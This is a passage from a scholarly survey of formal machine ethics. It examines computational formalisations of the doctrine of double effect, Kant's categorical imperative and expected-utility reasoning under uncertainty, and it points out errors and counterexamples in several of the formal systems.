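| Time to simulate events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check clause 4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Complies with the doctrine | Yes | No |

Checking clauses 1 and 3 took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave the program the duty to save the two people as a premise, to match experiments in which researchers tell participants to save them. The program derived the corresponding intention, but not the duty itself.

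Only clause 4 distinguishes the two cases. The program tests whether a harm is a means by removing every premise that mentions the things involved in the harm and checking whether the good effect still occurs. In the switching case, switching the trolley still saves the two people without the third person, so his death is a side effect. In the pushing case, removing him leaves nobody to push and the trolley kills the two, so his death counts as a means.

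This test removes the person as well as the harm, which causes trouble when the same person suffers the harm and enjoys the benefit. In the earlier example, a surgeon saves a patient's life by a painful operation. If we delete every premise that mentions the patient, it no longer follows that the patient recovers, so the pain counts as a means to the recovery and the operation is forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord recognise that their definition becomes less intuitive when the two effects share an object, and offer it as a first attempt.

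The clauses about intention, which are supposed to distinguish double effect from utilitarianism, make no difference in these two cases. The agent who pushes the man intends to save two people and doesn't intend his death, so pushing passes clause 3. This is awkward for the doctrine of triple effect, a variant by the American philosopher Frances Kamm that permits using harm as a means as long as the agent doesn't intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their formalisation covers this variant. But if we drop clause 4 and rely on clause 3, as the variant seems to require, the program permits the push.

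They chose double effect partly because it fits people's judgments. In experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues, many participants made choices that agreed with the doctrine, whatever their background. However, two verdicts out of the 19 trolley problems in those experiments are a modest test. People may also judge robots differently. Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues found that participants gave similar answers about what a human and a robot should do, but blamed the robot more for doing nothing. This doesn't refute the doctrine, since an action's deontic status differs from the blame it deserves.

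### What the formal clauses permit

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left clause 5 out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances. The omission has a serious consequence if, for example, there is a third track with nobody on it.

| | Deaths | Act utilitarianism | Clauses 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | Forbidden | Fails clause 2 |
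| Switch to track 2 | 1 | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Switch to track 3 | 0 | Obligatory | Permissible |

Switching to track 2 isn't forbidden to begin with, saves more people than it kills, and does so without intending the death or using it as a means. The four clauses therefore permit the agent to kill someone needlessly, because they compare an action with a threshold and never with the other options. Clause 5 would exclude the killing, because the agent could avoid it. It would be simpler to require that no alternative achieve the same good with less harm, which needs only a comparison of outcomes.

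The threshold causes another difficulty because the program adds up utilities over time. Suppose each person dies when the trolley reaches them. The man on the track dies at moment 3 if the agent pushes him, and the other two die at moments 4 and 5 if the agent doesn't. If we add up to moment 5, pushing loses three units because the man is dead for three moments (3, 4 and 5), and gains three because one of the others would have been dead for two moments and the other for one. The net good is 0, so pushing fails clause 2. If we add up to moment 6, the loss is four units and the gain is five, so the net good is 1 and pushing passes. Each further moment adds another unit to the net good, which exceeds any threshold if the agent looks far enough ahead. The threshold of 0.5 therefore has no moral meaning until someone fixes how far ahead to look.

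If "do nothing" is one of the options, the second trolley case also becomes a dilemma in which every option is forbidden. Pushing fails clause 4, and doing nothing fails clause 2 because it achieves no net good. To avoid this, a designer has to exempt inaction or take its status from the prior theory.

Some of the printed formulas also don't match their explanations. As explained, clause 1 requires that the action not be forbidden. But the formula requires that there be no proof that the action is *not* forbidden, so an action that the premises expressly permit would fail. Removing one negation sign corrects this. According to its explanation, the test for means removes the premises that mention the things involved in the harm, but the formula keeps those premises and removes the others. The simulations gave the intended verdicts, so the program presumably follows the explanations. Still,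 a theorem prover can't detect such errors, because the wrong formula is as grammatical as the right one.

### Heroes and beliefs

Urmson's soldier, who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, fails clause 4 because the harm to his body is what protects them. The doctrine as stated therefore forbids a widely admired act. The group's revised version, which Govindarajulu and colleagues summarise, adds an exception to clause 4 for agents who know that the bad effects will fall only on themselves.

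The revision also changes clauses 1 and 2, which now require only that the agent *believes* the action isn't forbidden and *believes* its net good exceeds the threshold. This makes the doctrine easier for a robot to apply, since a robot can consult its own beliefs. But it also permits a disastrous action by someone sincerely mistaken about morality. A fanatic who believes that poisoning a reservoir is allowed and will do great good satisfies both clauses. The poisoning would fail the original clause 1 if the prior theory forbade poisoning people.

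### What other systems take in and give back

The double-effect program needs the agent's intentions, utilities, a description of causes and a prior ranking of actions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hope that it can also check systems that aren't based on logic, and they work out the least that such a system would have to reveal. They imagine two driverless cars with the same options and utilities, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a dog or a person, and each hits the dog. The car that likes killing dogs violates the doctrine because it intends the dog's death, while the other car complies. An inspector who sees only the cars' behaviour can't tell them apart. The inspector could ask each car what it intends, but would then have to trust the answer.

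Earlier programs for double effect used logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and "if" rules and the computer works out what follows. In 2015, Berreby and colleagues used answer set programming, a form of logic programming that returns the sets of statements that fit all the rules. They avoided counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different, but Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used them to decide whether a harm is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that neither system has proper operators for knowledge and intention, which leaves both open to contradictions like the one about Moe. This is a sound objection to using such systems for complicated reasoning about other minds, but it has less force for the two trolley cases, where the verdicts differ because of causes rather than anyone's state of mind.

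Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) created HERA, a software library that applies several principles to the same situation, which makes it easy to see where the principles disagree. The user describes the situation in a format called a causal agency model, and the library assesses it by utilitarianism, double effect and a principle inspired by Pareto. A robot called IMMANUEL uses the library to explain its ethical decisions to people. But Nallur and colleagues point out that the user chooses the principle, so the library alone doesn't determine what a robot should do when the principles conflict.

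Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, store the theories themselves as data. A file of a few kilobytes records, among other things, whether a theory judges by consequences, whose interests count and what its principles are. A machine could then load the theory that its owner accepts, without having to store all the owner's moral opinions. They compare four theories on a trolley case in which a railway's control system can divert a train from five people to one worker:

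| Theory | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Divert | Fewer people die |
| Egoism, on behalf of the railway company | Divert | One death harms profits less than five |
| Divine command | Don't divert | Diverting is direct killing |
| Kantianism | Don't divert | Diverting treats the worker as a mere means |

The last verdict conflicts with the test in the double-effect program. If the worker weren't there, diverting the train would still save the five, so by that test his death isn't a means. Two systems can thus contain the same word, apply it to almost the same case and reach opposite results. (Later programs formalise Kant's tests in much more detail.)

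Such a file also preserves any vagueness in the theory. Rautenbach and Keet describe utilitarianism as the view that the right action increases overall happiness at the smallest emotional cost. This description, like "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", sets two aims without specifying what to do when they conflict.

LogiKEy, a framework by Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues, uses higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties as well as about things. This makes it possible to define other logics within higher-order logic. For example, one can treat a sentence as a property of possible worlds and define "it is obligatory that *p*" as "*p* holds in all the acceptable worlds". Existing proof software can then work with the deontic logic, and designers can replace that logic if it gives bad results.

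Rautenbach and Keet summarise an application to European data protection law. The system takes simple true-or-false facts, such as that someone is a European citizen and that a company processed their data unlawfully. It returns a verdict with an explanation, here that a wrong has occurred and the company ought to erase the data. The duty to erase arises from the breach of another duty, as in Chisholm's puzzle. Rautenbach and Keet object that the framework can't determine whether a benefit outweighs a harm unless someone adds an ethical theory. That is true of any logic, which is why the first of the Four Steps is to choose a theory.

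| System | What it takes in | What it gives back |
|---|---|---|
| Double-effect program | Prior prohibitions, utilities, intentions, causes | Whether an action meets clauses 1 to 4 |
| Answer set programs | Facts and "if" rules | Sets of statements that fit the rules |
| HERA | A causal agency model and a choice of principle | An assessment of the situation by that principle |
| Theories as data files | A theory's principles and whose interests count | A file for another program to reason with |
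| LogiKEy | A deontic logic, rules and true-or-false facts | A verdict and an explanation |

### How far the approach has come

In their part of the paper by Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu claim it is a theorem that artificial moral agents exist today. The theorem follows from three definitions: an agent turns perceptions into actions, an agent is moral if it is capable of the Four Steps, and an agent has free will, roughly, if there are actions it could take but won't. Nallur and Louise Dennis accept that the theorem follows from the definitions but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent. How convincing the proof is depends on its premises, as with the codes for the intensive-care robots.

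Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also disagree with Dennis about machine learning. They think it mathematically impossible to automate ethics by learning from data alone, because ethical principles are statements and have to be applied to circumstances that no past data include. This shows that we need to state a principle to judge whether a system follows it, but a system could still learn to behave as the principle requires, just as a child can learn to speak correctly without reciting the rules of grammar. Dennis thinks that learned approaches may be enough for some applications, that others need rigorous proof, and that even a correct prover can go wrong if someone gives it the wrong facts.

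All four contributors nevertheless agree that most current systems whose decisions have an ethical impact should use formalised ethical reasoning, though it isn't clear that one formalisation is best. Combining such reasoning with systems that learn has proved harder. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) calls joining sophisticated ethical theories to adaptive learning in a single architecture "an open challenge", especially where an agent must reason under uncertainty about other people's beliefs and intentions.

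## Formalising Kant's tests

The systems described so far give a deontic status to actions, but Immanuel Kant applied his tests to maxims. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and it specifies an action, its circumstances and its purpose. An example is "When I am short of money, I will make a false promise to repay a loan in order to get cash."

Suppose a nurse injects a patient with a sedative. Her maxim is presumably permissible if she wants to help him sleep, but it is forbidden if she wants to search his wallet while he is unconscious, even though the injection looks the same. Whether she may give the sedative depends on why she is giving it, so to fit Kant's ethics into the schema, we let *x* stand for a maxim instead of an action and apply the tests of completeness and consistency to maxims.

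Not everyone accepts this change. Mill held that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing whether they act from duty or in the hope of payment, and that the motive affects only our opinion of the rescuer. On such a view, the nurse's injection is permissible and only the theft is wrong. Then if a colleague interrupts her before she reaches the wallet, she has done nothing wrong, which is hard to believe.

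Kant gave several versions of his basic principle, the categorical imperative. Programmers have formalised two of them:

- **Universal law.** Act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law.
- **Humanity.** Never treat people, including yourself, merely as a means, but always also as ends.

### Means and ends in a causal model

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added the test about means and ends to the HERA library. Their program needs a model of the situation that contains:

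- the agent's possible actions, and the goals of each;
- background facts and possible consequences, with an equation for each consequence that determines when it occurs;
- the people involved, including the agent;
- a list of which actions and consequences affect which people, and whether for better or worse.

One event causes another, in their sense, if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. An action treats a person as an end if and only if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects that person negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of "treated as a means":

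- **Narrow reading.** The action, or something it causes, affects the person and also helps to cause one of the action's goals.
- **Broad reading.** The action, or something it causes, affects the person.

An action is permissible if and only if it treats as an end everyone it treats as a means. In symbols, *a* is permissible ↔ ∀*p* (Means(*p*) → End(*p*)).

In one of their cases, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness. The program reasons as follows:

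1. The flowers make Alice happy, which affects her.
2. Alice's happiness causes Celia's, which is Bob's goal. So Bob treats Alice as a means.
3. Celia's happiness doesn't affect Alice, so none of Bob's goals benefits Alice. So Bob doesn't treat her as an end.
4. Giving the flowers is therefore forbidden.

If we add Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, giving the flowers becomes permissible, although the events are the same. Utilitarianism and double effect permit the gift in both versions, since it harms nobody.

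The verdict on the first version seems too severe. Lindner and Bentzen accept that their rule is demanding. Under it, taxi passengers must make the driver's earnings one of their goals, and people who defend themselves against a murderer must aim to keep the murderer out of jail. Many readers of Kant would instead ask whether Alice could consent to what Bob is doing, but the model doesn't represent consent. She probably could consent, since few people mind receiving flowers for a reason like this.

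The rule correctly permits some harm to the person one is trying to help. When someone has a leg amputated in order to survive, the amputation is a means, but the goal is survival, which benefits the same person, so the rule permits it. The double-effect program wrongly forbade a painful operation of this kind.

The two readings differ on the runaway trolley case. Suppose the agent pulls a lever to save five people, and the trolley kills one person on the other track. On the narrow reading, this person isn't treated as a means, because the five would survive even if he did not die, so pulling the lever is permissible. On the broad reading, pulling the lever is forbidden, because it affects him and none of the agent's goals benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

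They also consider a case in which Alice is drowning and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. According to their equation, Alice drowns if there has been an accident and Bob doesn't rescue her. Both readings make refraining permissible, because Bob isn't using Alice for anything.

On the broad reading, this result depends on how one writes the equation. Suppose we replace "Bob doesn't rescue her" with "Bob refrains". Bob must either rescue Alice or refrain, so Alice drowns in the same cases under both equations. But the program tests for causes by switching off one item at a time while keeping the rest fixed. Switching off "refrains" changes nothing under the original equation, because the term doesn't appear in it. Under the rewritten one, it prevents Alice from drowning, so refraining counts as a cause of her death. Refraining then affects her without any goal that benefits her, so it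 is forbidden.

Lindner and Bentzen require the rescue by adding a "meritorious principle", which says that the agent should choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. How much each person gains makes no difference. In the medicine case, if the robot's goals include every patient's benefit, options 1 and 2 tie with three patients each, so the principle excludes only leaving the medicine unused.

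The principle doesn't help with another of Kant's examples, a talented person who would rather enjoy life than develop his talent. Both enjoying life and becoming a great artist benefit him, so they tie. Lindner and Bentzen could have added an audience that would enjoy his art, but they didn't because Kant considered developing one's talent a duty to oneself.

### Reasons that everyone could act on

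The universal law test connects naturally with programming, because many programs already consist of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim proposed testing such rules directly. (This is John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University, not the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker.) They call such a rule an action plan and write it as C(*a*) ⇒ A(*a*), where agent *a* takes the reasons C as sufficient to justify the action A.

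They defend the test by arguing that the validity of someone's reasoning can't depend on who that person is. If certain reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone who has them. I must therefore be able to believe that my reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted on them.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, restate this as a biconditional. An action plan is generalisable if and only if

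◇P( ∀*x* (C(*x*) ⇒ A(*x*)) ∧ C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I would like one and can get away with it. If everyone stole under these conditions, the shop would lock up its watches, and I could no longer get away with it. The formula is false, so the plan isn't generalisable. Kim and colleagues suggest checking claims like this by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

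Some innocent plans can also seem to fail because they are misdescribed. A commuter takes the 6.40 train because she likes a quiet carriage and that train is half empty. If everyone who likes a quiet carriage took the 6.40, it would be full. But she would take another train if it were quieter, so her real plan is probably to take whichever train is least crowded. If everyone did that, passengers would spread out, and her reason could still hold.

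Generalisability is one of three necessary conditions for an ethical plan. The second, respect for autonomy, covers murder and serious injury. Roughly, my plan must not be inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan unless that person has given informed consent. If I pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed, I don't violate her autonomy, because she planned to cross only when no cars were coming. The third condition is that no other plan that meets the first two would produce more utility.

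Kim and colleagues don't claim that the three conditions are exhaustive. Their "if and only if" therefore defines "generalisable" rather than "permissible", and a plan that passes all three tests may still be forbidden.

It is also unclear whose plan a machine carries out. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so the tests determine which rules a human may ethically put into the machine. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, likewise argues that Kant's ethics can guide AI systems even if they aren't moral agents in Kant's sense.

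### The universal law in a theorem prover

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented the universal law test in Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs and can find many of them automatically. The implementation builds on LogiKEy's version of a deontic logic with a special symbol for conditional duties. A maxim is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal, and Singh defines the following terms:

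- An agent **wills** a maxim if and only if the agent does A whenever C holds.
- A maxim is **effective** for an agent if and only if G comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
- A maxim is **not universalisable** if and only if it would not be effective if everyone willed it.
- A maxim is **well-formed** if and only if its circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal.

The universal law then becomes a single rule, on which a well-formed maxim is forbidden if it isn't universalisable.

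These definitions follow the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that a bad maxim involves a practical contradiction, in which the act would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone did it for that purpose. On an older view, the contradiction is logical. If everyone made false promises, for example, nobody would accept promises, so there could be no false promises either. But the older view doesn't explain what is wrong with murder, because killing would still be possible if everyone did it.

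Singh found that the universal law is inconsistent if it also applies to badly formed maxims, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". A contradiction could arise from the maxim "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to live forever". Nobody will live forever, so the maxim isn't effective, and the law would forbid it if it weren't restricted to well-formed maxims. I would then have a duty, when I am eating breakfast, not to be eating breakfast. I can't fulfil that duty, which contradicts the principle in the underlying logic that "ought" implies "can".

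Singh thinks this result is philosophically interesting because a badly formed maxim can't guide anyone's actions. That seems right. The restriction also excludes very little, since nobody deliberates about whether to eat breakfast while already eating it.

Singh then applied the system to some well-known cases. He used Isabelle to prove that lying is forbidden and joking is permissible, on the grounds that a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it and a joke doesn't need to be believed. He also used it to prove that one may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Korsgaard had argued that such a murderer must be hiding his intentions, so the maxim is one of lying to a liar.

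However, the printed proof about lying doesn't support this explanation. Its assumptions include a definition of lying and the claim that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it, but no step uses either. The cause seems to be a misplaced negation sign in the definition of "well-formed". According to the explanation, it must be possible for the circumstances to hold without the agent doing the act, but the formula requires that the circumstances hold and the agent doesn't do the act in every possible world.

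If the agent never does the act, there is no world in which everyone wills the maxim. It is then trivially true that the maxim wouldn't be effective if everyone willed it, so the misplaced negation sign makes every well-formed maxim forbidden, including maxims about jokes. If "permissible" has its usual meaning of "not forbidden", Isabelle could prove that jokes are permissible only from assumptions that contradict the universal law rule or one another. Moving the negation sign would correct the definition but require new proofs.

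Singh also compared the system with two others, using eight tests based on the philosophical literature:

| Test | Logic without the universal law | Moshe Kroy's version (1976) | Singh's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universal law adds something to the logic | No | Yes | Yes |
| What is obligatory for one person is obligatory for all | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
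| A duty to do two things is a duty to do each | No | No | Yes |
| Acts that not everyone could do are forbidden | No | No | Yes |
| The system represents maxims | No | No | Yes |
| It can forbid acts that depend on conventions, such as false promises | No | No | Yes |
| It can forbid natural acts, such as murder | No | No | Yes |

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singh used them during development and revised the system until it passed. Several of them also check only whether the system can forbid certain acts, so a rule that forbids every well-formed maxim would pass those. A test of whether the system permits a harmless act, such as brushing one's teeth, would have been useful.

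### A proof that false promises are wrong

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a new logic for the same purpose, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. (The paper is Olson's preprint and has not been through peer review.) A maxim has only two parts here, an act and a purpose. If Karli makes a false promise to Jan in order to get money for travelling, her maxim is:

For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) )

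To turn this into a universal law, the logic replaces the names with variables. "Karli" becomes "everyone" because she is the agent, and "Jan" becomes "someone" because Jan doesn't appear in the purpose. The law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.

If M is a maxim, UL(M) is its universal law and Γ is a set of facts about the world, then M is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from Γ and the assumption that the agent wills both M and UL(M). Otherwise, M is forbidden. An act is obligatory for a purpose if and only if omitting it for that purpose is forbidden.

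Two rules about the will are especially important. Nobody can will something and also its opposite, and whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Olson's proof uses three facts:

- **Others.** Someone besides Karli wills to have travel money.
- **Belief.** A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it.
- **Trust.** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

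The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Karli wills the universal law. By *Others*, she wills a world in which someone makes a false promise.
2. By *Trust*, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises.
3. By *Belief*, she wills that her own false promise does not bring her the money.
4. Suppose she also wills her maxim. Anyone who acts for a purpose must take the act to be a cause of it. So she wills that her false promise does bring her the money.
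5. She therefore wills something and its opposite, which is impossible. Her maxim is forbidden.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't need the universal law. *Trust* implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's belief in promises. When Karli wills her maxim, she wills that she makes a false promise. Steps 2 to 5 then follow without step 1, so she would contradict herself even if nobody else lied. This makes the test pointless, since Kant asked what would happen if *everyone* acted as she does.

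Olson recognises part of this problem, noting that promising can survive occasional lies. The logic can't yet express this because it has "all" and "some" but not "most". With a more realistic premise, that people stop believing promises when most of them are false, Karli's own lie would no longer be enough to end that belief, and the test would depend on the universal law.

The law does make a difference in Olson's proof about murder. Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. If everyone with this purpose did the same, someone else who wanted the job would murder Karli, and she wouldn't keep it. Her own murder of the rival doesn't have this result, so the contradiction depends on everyone acting on the maxim. In another case, Karli is a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save his life. The operation would still work if every surgeon did it, and Olson concludes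 that it is permissible.

The rule that agents will everything implied by what they will is too strong. In the proofs, Olson also lets these implications depend on the facts in Γ, so agents end up willing every one of those facts. Suppose a tennis player wears lucky socks in order to win, and Γ includes the fact that socks don't win matches. Wearing them for this purpose means willing that they cause a victory. But the player also wills that they don't, because that is a fact in Γ. The maxim is therefore forbidden, even though the superstition is harmless.

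### Where the verdicts differ

The four approaches apply different conditions to different things:

| | What has the status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and Bentzen | An action with its goals | Permissible if and only if everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end |
| Hooker and Kim | An action with the reasons for it | Permissible only if the reasons could still hold when everyone with those reasons acts on them |
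| Singh | Circumstances, act and goal | Forbidden if well-formed and not effective when everyone wills it |
| Olson | An act with its purpose | Permissible if and only if willing the maxim and its universal law leads to no contradiction |

Only Lindner and Bentzen's condition and Olson's are full biconditionals for "permissible". The others can only show that something is forbidden.

All four condemn lying promises or lies in general, but for different reasons. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Bob borrows $100 from Alice and plans never to return it. This is forbidden because his goal harms her, whatever would happen if other people did the same. Hooker and Kim condemn lying for convenience because, if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies and the liar's reasons would no longer hold.

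Lindner and Bentzen's basic rule permits a policy of never helping anyone, since people who keep to themselves don't treat anyone as a means. Olson's logic forbids it. If Karli wants more leisure and so helps nobody, the universal law is that nobody who wants leisure helps anyone. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help. Karli therefore wills a world in which she is dead, although she has to be alive to will anything. Olson infers that she must help someone at some point. Oddly, the formal version of this duty is to help someone *in order to have leisure*, because obligations keep the purpose of the forbidden maxim.

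The disagreement largely disappears if we return to a single drowning person. Suppose Karli leaves Jan to drown because rescuing her would interrupt a picnic. Olson's procedure replaces "Jan" with "someone", so the universal law is that everyone who wants leisure leaves *someone* without help. In that world Karli can still get all the help she needs from other people, so there is no contradiction and her maxim is permissible. Most people would consider leaving Jan to drown much worse than a general reluctance to help.

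Hooker and Kim's generalisation principle also seems to permit leaving Jan to drown, since Karli could enjoy her picnic even if everyone did the same. But their utility principle would require the rescue, as would Lindner and Bentzen's meritorious principle. Both principles add up benefits or people, so the duty to rescue comes from a part of each theory that resembles utilitarianism.

### Who chooses the description

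An old objection to the universal law test is that people can pass it by describing their maxims narrowly enough. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". If everyone acted on this maxim, only the few people called John Doe would lie, so trust would survive and the lies would work.

Singh's requirement that maxims be well-formed doesn't exclude this one, because being called John Doe doesn't involve lying or getting money. Excluding it on the grounds that the name is morally irrelevant would require giving the program a list of relevant circumstances, and drawing up that list is itself a moral task. Singh accepts this as a limitation.

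A bad description can also make an innocent maxim fail. "When I am a man, I will marry a man" may seem to be forbidden, because there would be no more children if every man married a man. Singh reports that Kantians often replace it with "When I love a man, I will marry him", which everyone can follow. This better describes why people marry, but one has to know something about marriage to see that.

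Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly to prevent this kind of tailoring. The logic also generalises names automatically, so Karli can't escape by saying that she lies only to Jan. But she can tailor the purpose instead. If she wants money for a trip to a village that nobody else wants to visit, the universal law applies only to her. Her maxim still fails on Olson's premise about trust, because one lie is enough to destroy all promising. It would pass on the more realistic premise, so correcting the proof brings back the old objection about tailoring.

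Olson takes the maxim as given and admits that a true description of an act can conceal what matters. For example, one could describe Karli's murder as destroying a collection of cells. Lindner and Bentzen's program doesn't use universal laws, but whoever builds the model still has to choose the goals, and adding one goal reversed the verdict in the flowers case.

Hooker and Kim have the best answer to the objection. They require the reasons in a plan to be the most general ones that the agent treats as sufficient. Suppose an ambulance driver without a patient uses the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss and the traffic is heavy. These circumstances are so rare that he could still get away with it if every driver in them did the same. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that it is important to be on time.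 If all drivers used their sirens for that reason, the city would put a stop to it, so his plan fails the test.

This makes the choice of description a factual question about what else the driver would do. John Doe would probably lie for easy money under any name, so his real maxim doesn't mention his name. But the rule doesn't exclude sincerely peculiar reasons. A driver who is terrified of his boss, and would never misuse the siren for any other reason, has described his plan correctly and passes the test.

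A robot's reasons are easier to inspect than a driver's because its rules are written in code. In a position paper in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu 2024), John Hooker argues that including the reasons in a rule also handles exceptions, because the rule can specify exactly when it applies. But he assumes that each rule states the most general conditions for its action. A programmer could avoid the test by writing a thousand narrow rules, each of which lets a delivery robot block the ambulance bay at one address. Each rule would pass separately, but together they would let the robot park in ambulance bays whenever it was convenient. Someone has to recognise that the thousand rules amount to one plan, a task Hooker and Kim leave to humans.

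## Deciding under uncertainty and with limited computation

Even when everyone agrees on how to describe an action, an agent may be unable to tell whether the action meets the condition of a biconditional. The agent may not have access to the relevant fact, or may not have enough time to work out the answer. The agent may then be unable to use the biconditional to decide what to do, even if it is true.

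### Jackson's three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson published a well-known case of this kind in 1991. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, and the doctor can't find out which is which. Suppose relief is worth 70 points, a cure 100 and death −1,000.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
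|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

According to the utilitarian biconditionals, the doctor ought to give whichever drug is the cure. She doesn't know which drug that is, but she can be certain that giving drug A is forbidden, because one of the others would do more good. Yet A is plainly the sensible choice. A robot that acts only when it can prove an action permissible could not give any drug, since it could prove that A is forbidden but not that B or C is permissible.

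Moore held in *Ethics* that an action's actual results determine whether it is right, and that whether the agent deserves blame is a separate question. This distinction works well for a doctor whose prescription kills a patient through an allergy nobody could have foreseen. She acted wrongly, but she is excused because she didn't know it. But a follower of Moore has to praise the doctor who gives drug A for deliberately doing something she knows to be wrong.

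Jackson preferred to change the condition. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For drug B, this is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. If we replace utility with expected utility in all three biconditionals, giving drug A becomes obligatory and giving B or C is forbidden. Giving B would be obligatory only if the doctor were more than 97.3 per cent sure that it was the cure, since 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) exceeds 70 only if *p* is greater than 1,070/1,100.

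The new condition also explains why it can be right to gather information. Suppose a test would identify the cure, but the delay would make the outcome 5 points worse. Testing first and then giving the cure is worth 95. Testing first is forbidden if we go by actual utility, because giving the cure immediately would be worth 100. It is obligatory if we go by expected utility, because the best option without testing has an expected utility of only 70.

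The biconditionals look almost the same as before, but "context" now has to include probabilities as well as circumstances. Two doctors with identical patients and identical drugs can have different duties if only one of them has seen a laboratory report. We also have to specify whose probabilities count:

- If they are physical chances, B already either cures or kills, so its chance of curing is 1 or 0 and A is forbidden again.
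- If they are the doctor's own beliefs, a careless doctor who feels sure for no reason that B is the cure ought to give it.
- If they are the probabilities that her evidence supports, neither problem arises. But she may misjudge her evidence, and then she can again be mistaken about what she ought to do.

Feldman argued in 2006 that expected utility doesn't make utilitarianism more practical. To apply it in full, an agent would have to list every alternative and every possible outcome, and give each outcome a value and a probability. The doctor can do this only because the simplified case has just three drugs and two possibilities.

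Prohibitions also need revising when outcomes are uncertain. A rule against killing bystanders would forbid all driving if it covered every action with some chance of killing one. A natural remedy is to forbid an action only if that chance is above a threshold, say 5 per cent. Two actions with independent risks of 4 per cent each are then both permissible, but doing both carries a risk of nearly 8 per cent. Under this rule, whether the agent may do both depends on whether we count them as one action or two, a problem Jackson and Michael Smith raised in 2006.

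### Looking back from each outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a method for deciding under uncertainty, called hypothetical retrospection, that isn't tied to any one moral theory. The agent imagines looking back on the decision from each possible outcome, and tries to find an action that wouldn't seem to have been a mistake from any of them, given what the agent knew when deciding.

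Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. In their first example, an agent can either take an apple or toss a coin that wins a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. The agent should toss the coin. If it loses, it can still defend the choice because the chance was worth taking, whereas taking the apple would mean passing up a good chance of something far better.

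An *ethical decision problem*, in their sense, contains the available actions, a set of true-or-false facts that the actions can change, the utilities of those facts, and a list of forbidden facts. Each action has one or more *branches*, which are sequences of events with probabilities. The program assumes that it was acceptable to choose an action, whichever branch results, unless a branch of a rival action "attacks" this claim. An attack succeeds if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

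1. Did this branch violate a moral principle that the rival branch did not?
2. Was this action more likely than the rival to violate the principle?

For utilitarianism, the questions are whether this branch has lower utility than the rival branch, and whether this action had lower expected utility than the rival action. If any actions have no branches open to attack, exactly those actions are permissible. Otherwise, the permissible actions are those whose unattacked branches have the highest total probability.

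In Jackson's case, only drug A is permissible. If the doctor gives A and later learns that B was the cure, this doesn't count against her choice, because B had a lower expected utility. If she gives B and the patient dies, the claim that B was acceptable fails, because A would have turned out better and she could have expected it to.

With a single utility scale and no other principles, this procedure always selects the action with the highest expected utility, unless there is a tie. Nothing can attack the best action, since an attack requires a rival with at least as high an expected utility. Every other action has at least one branch worse than some branch of the best action, so it can be attacked. In these cases, hypothetical retrospection can explain the expected-utility verdict but doesn't change it.

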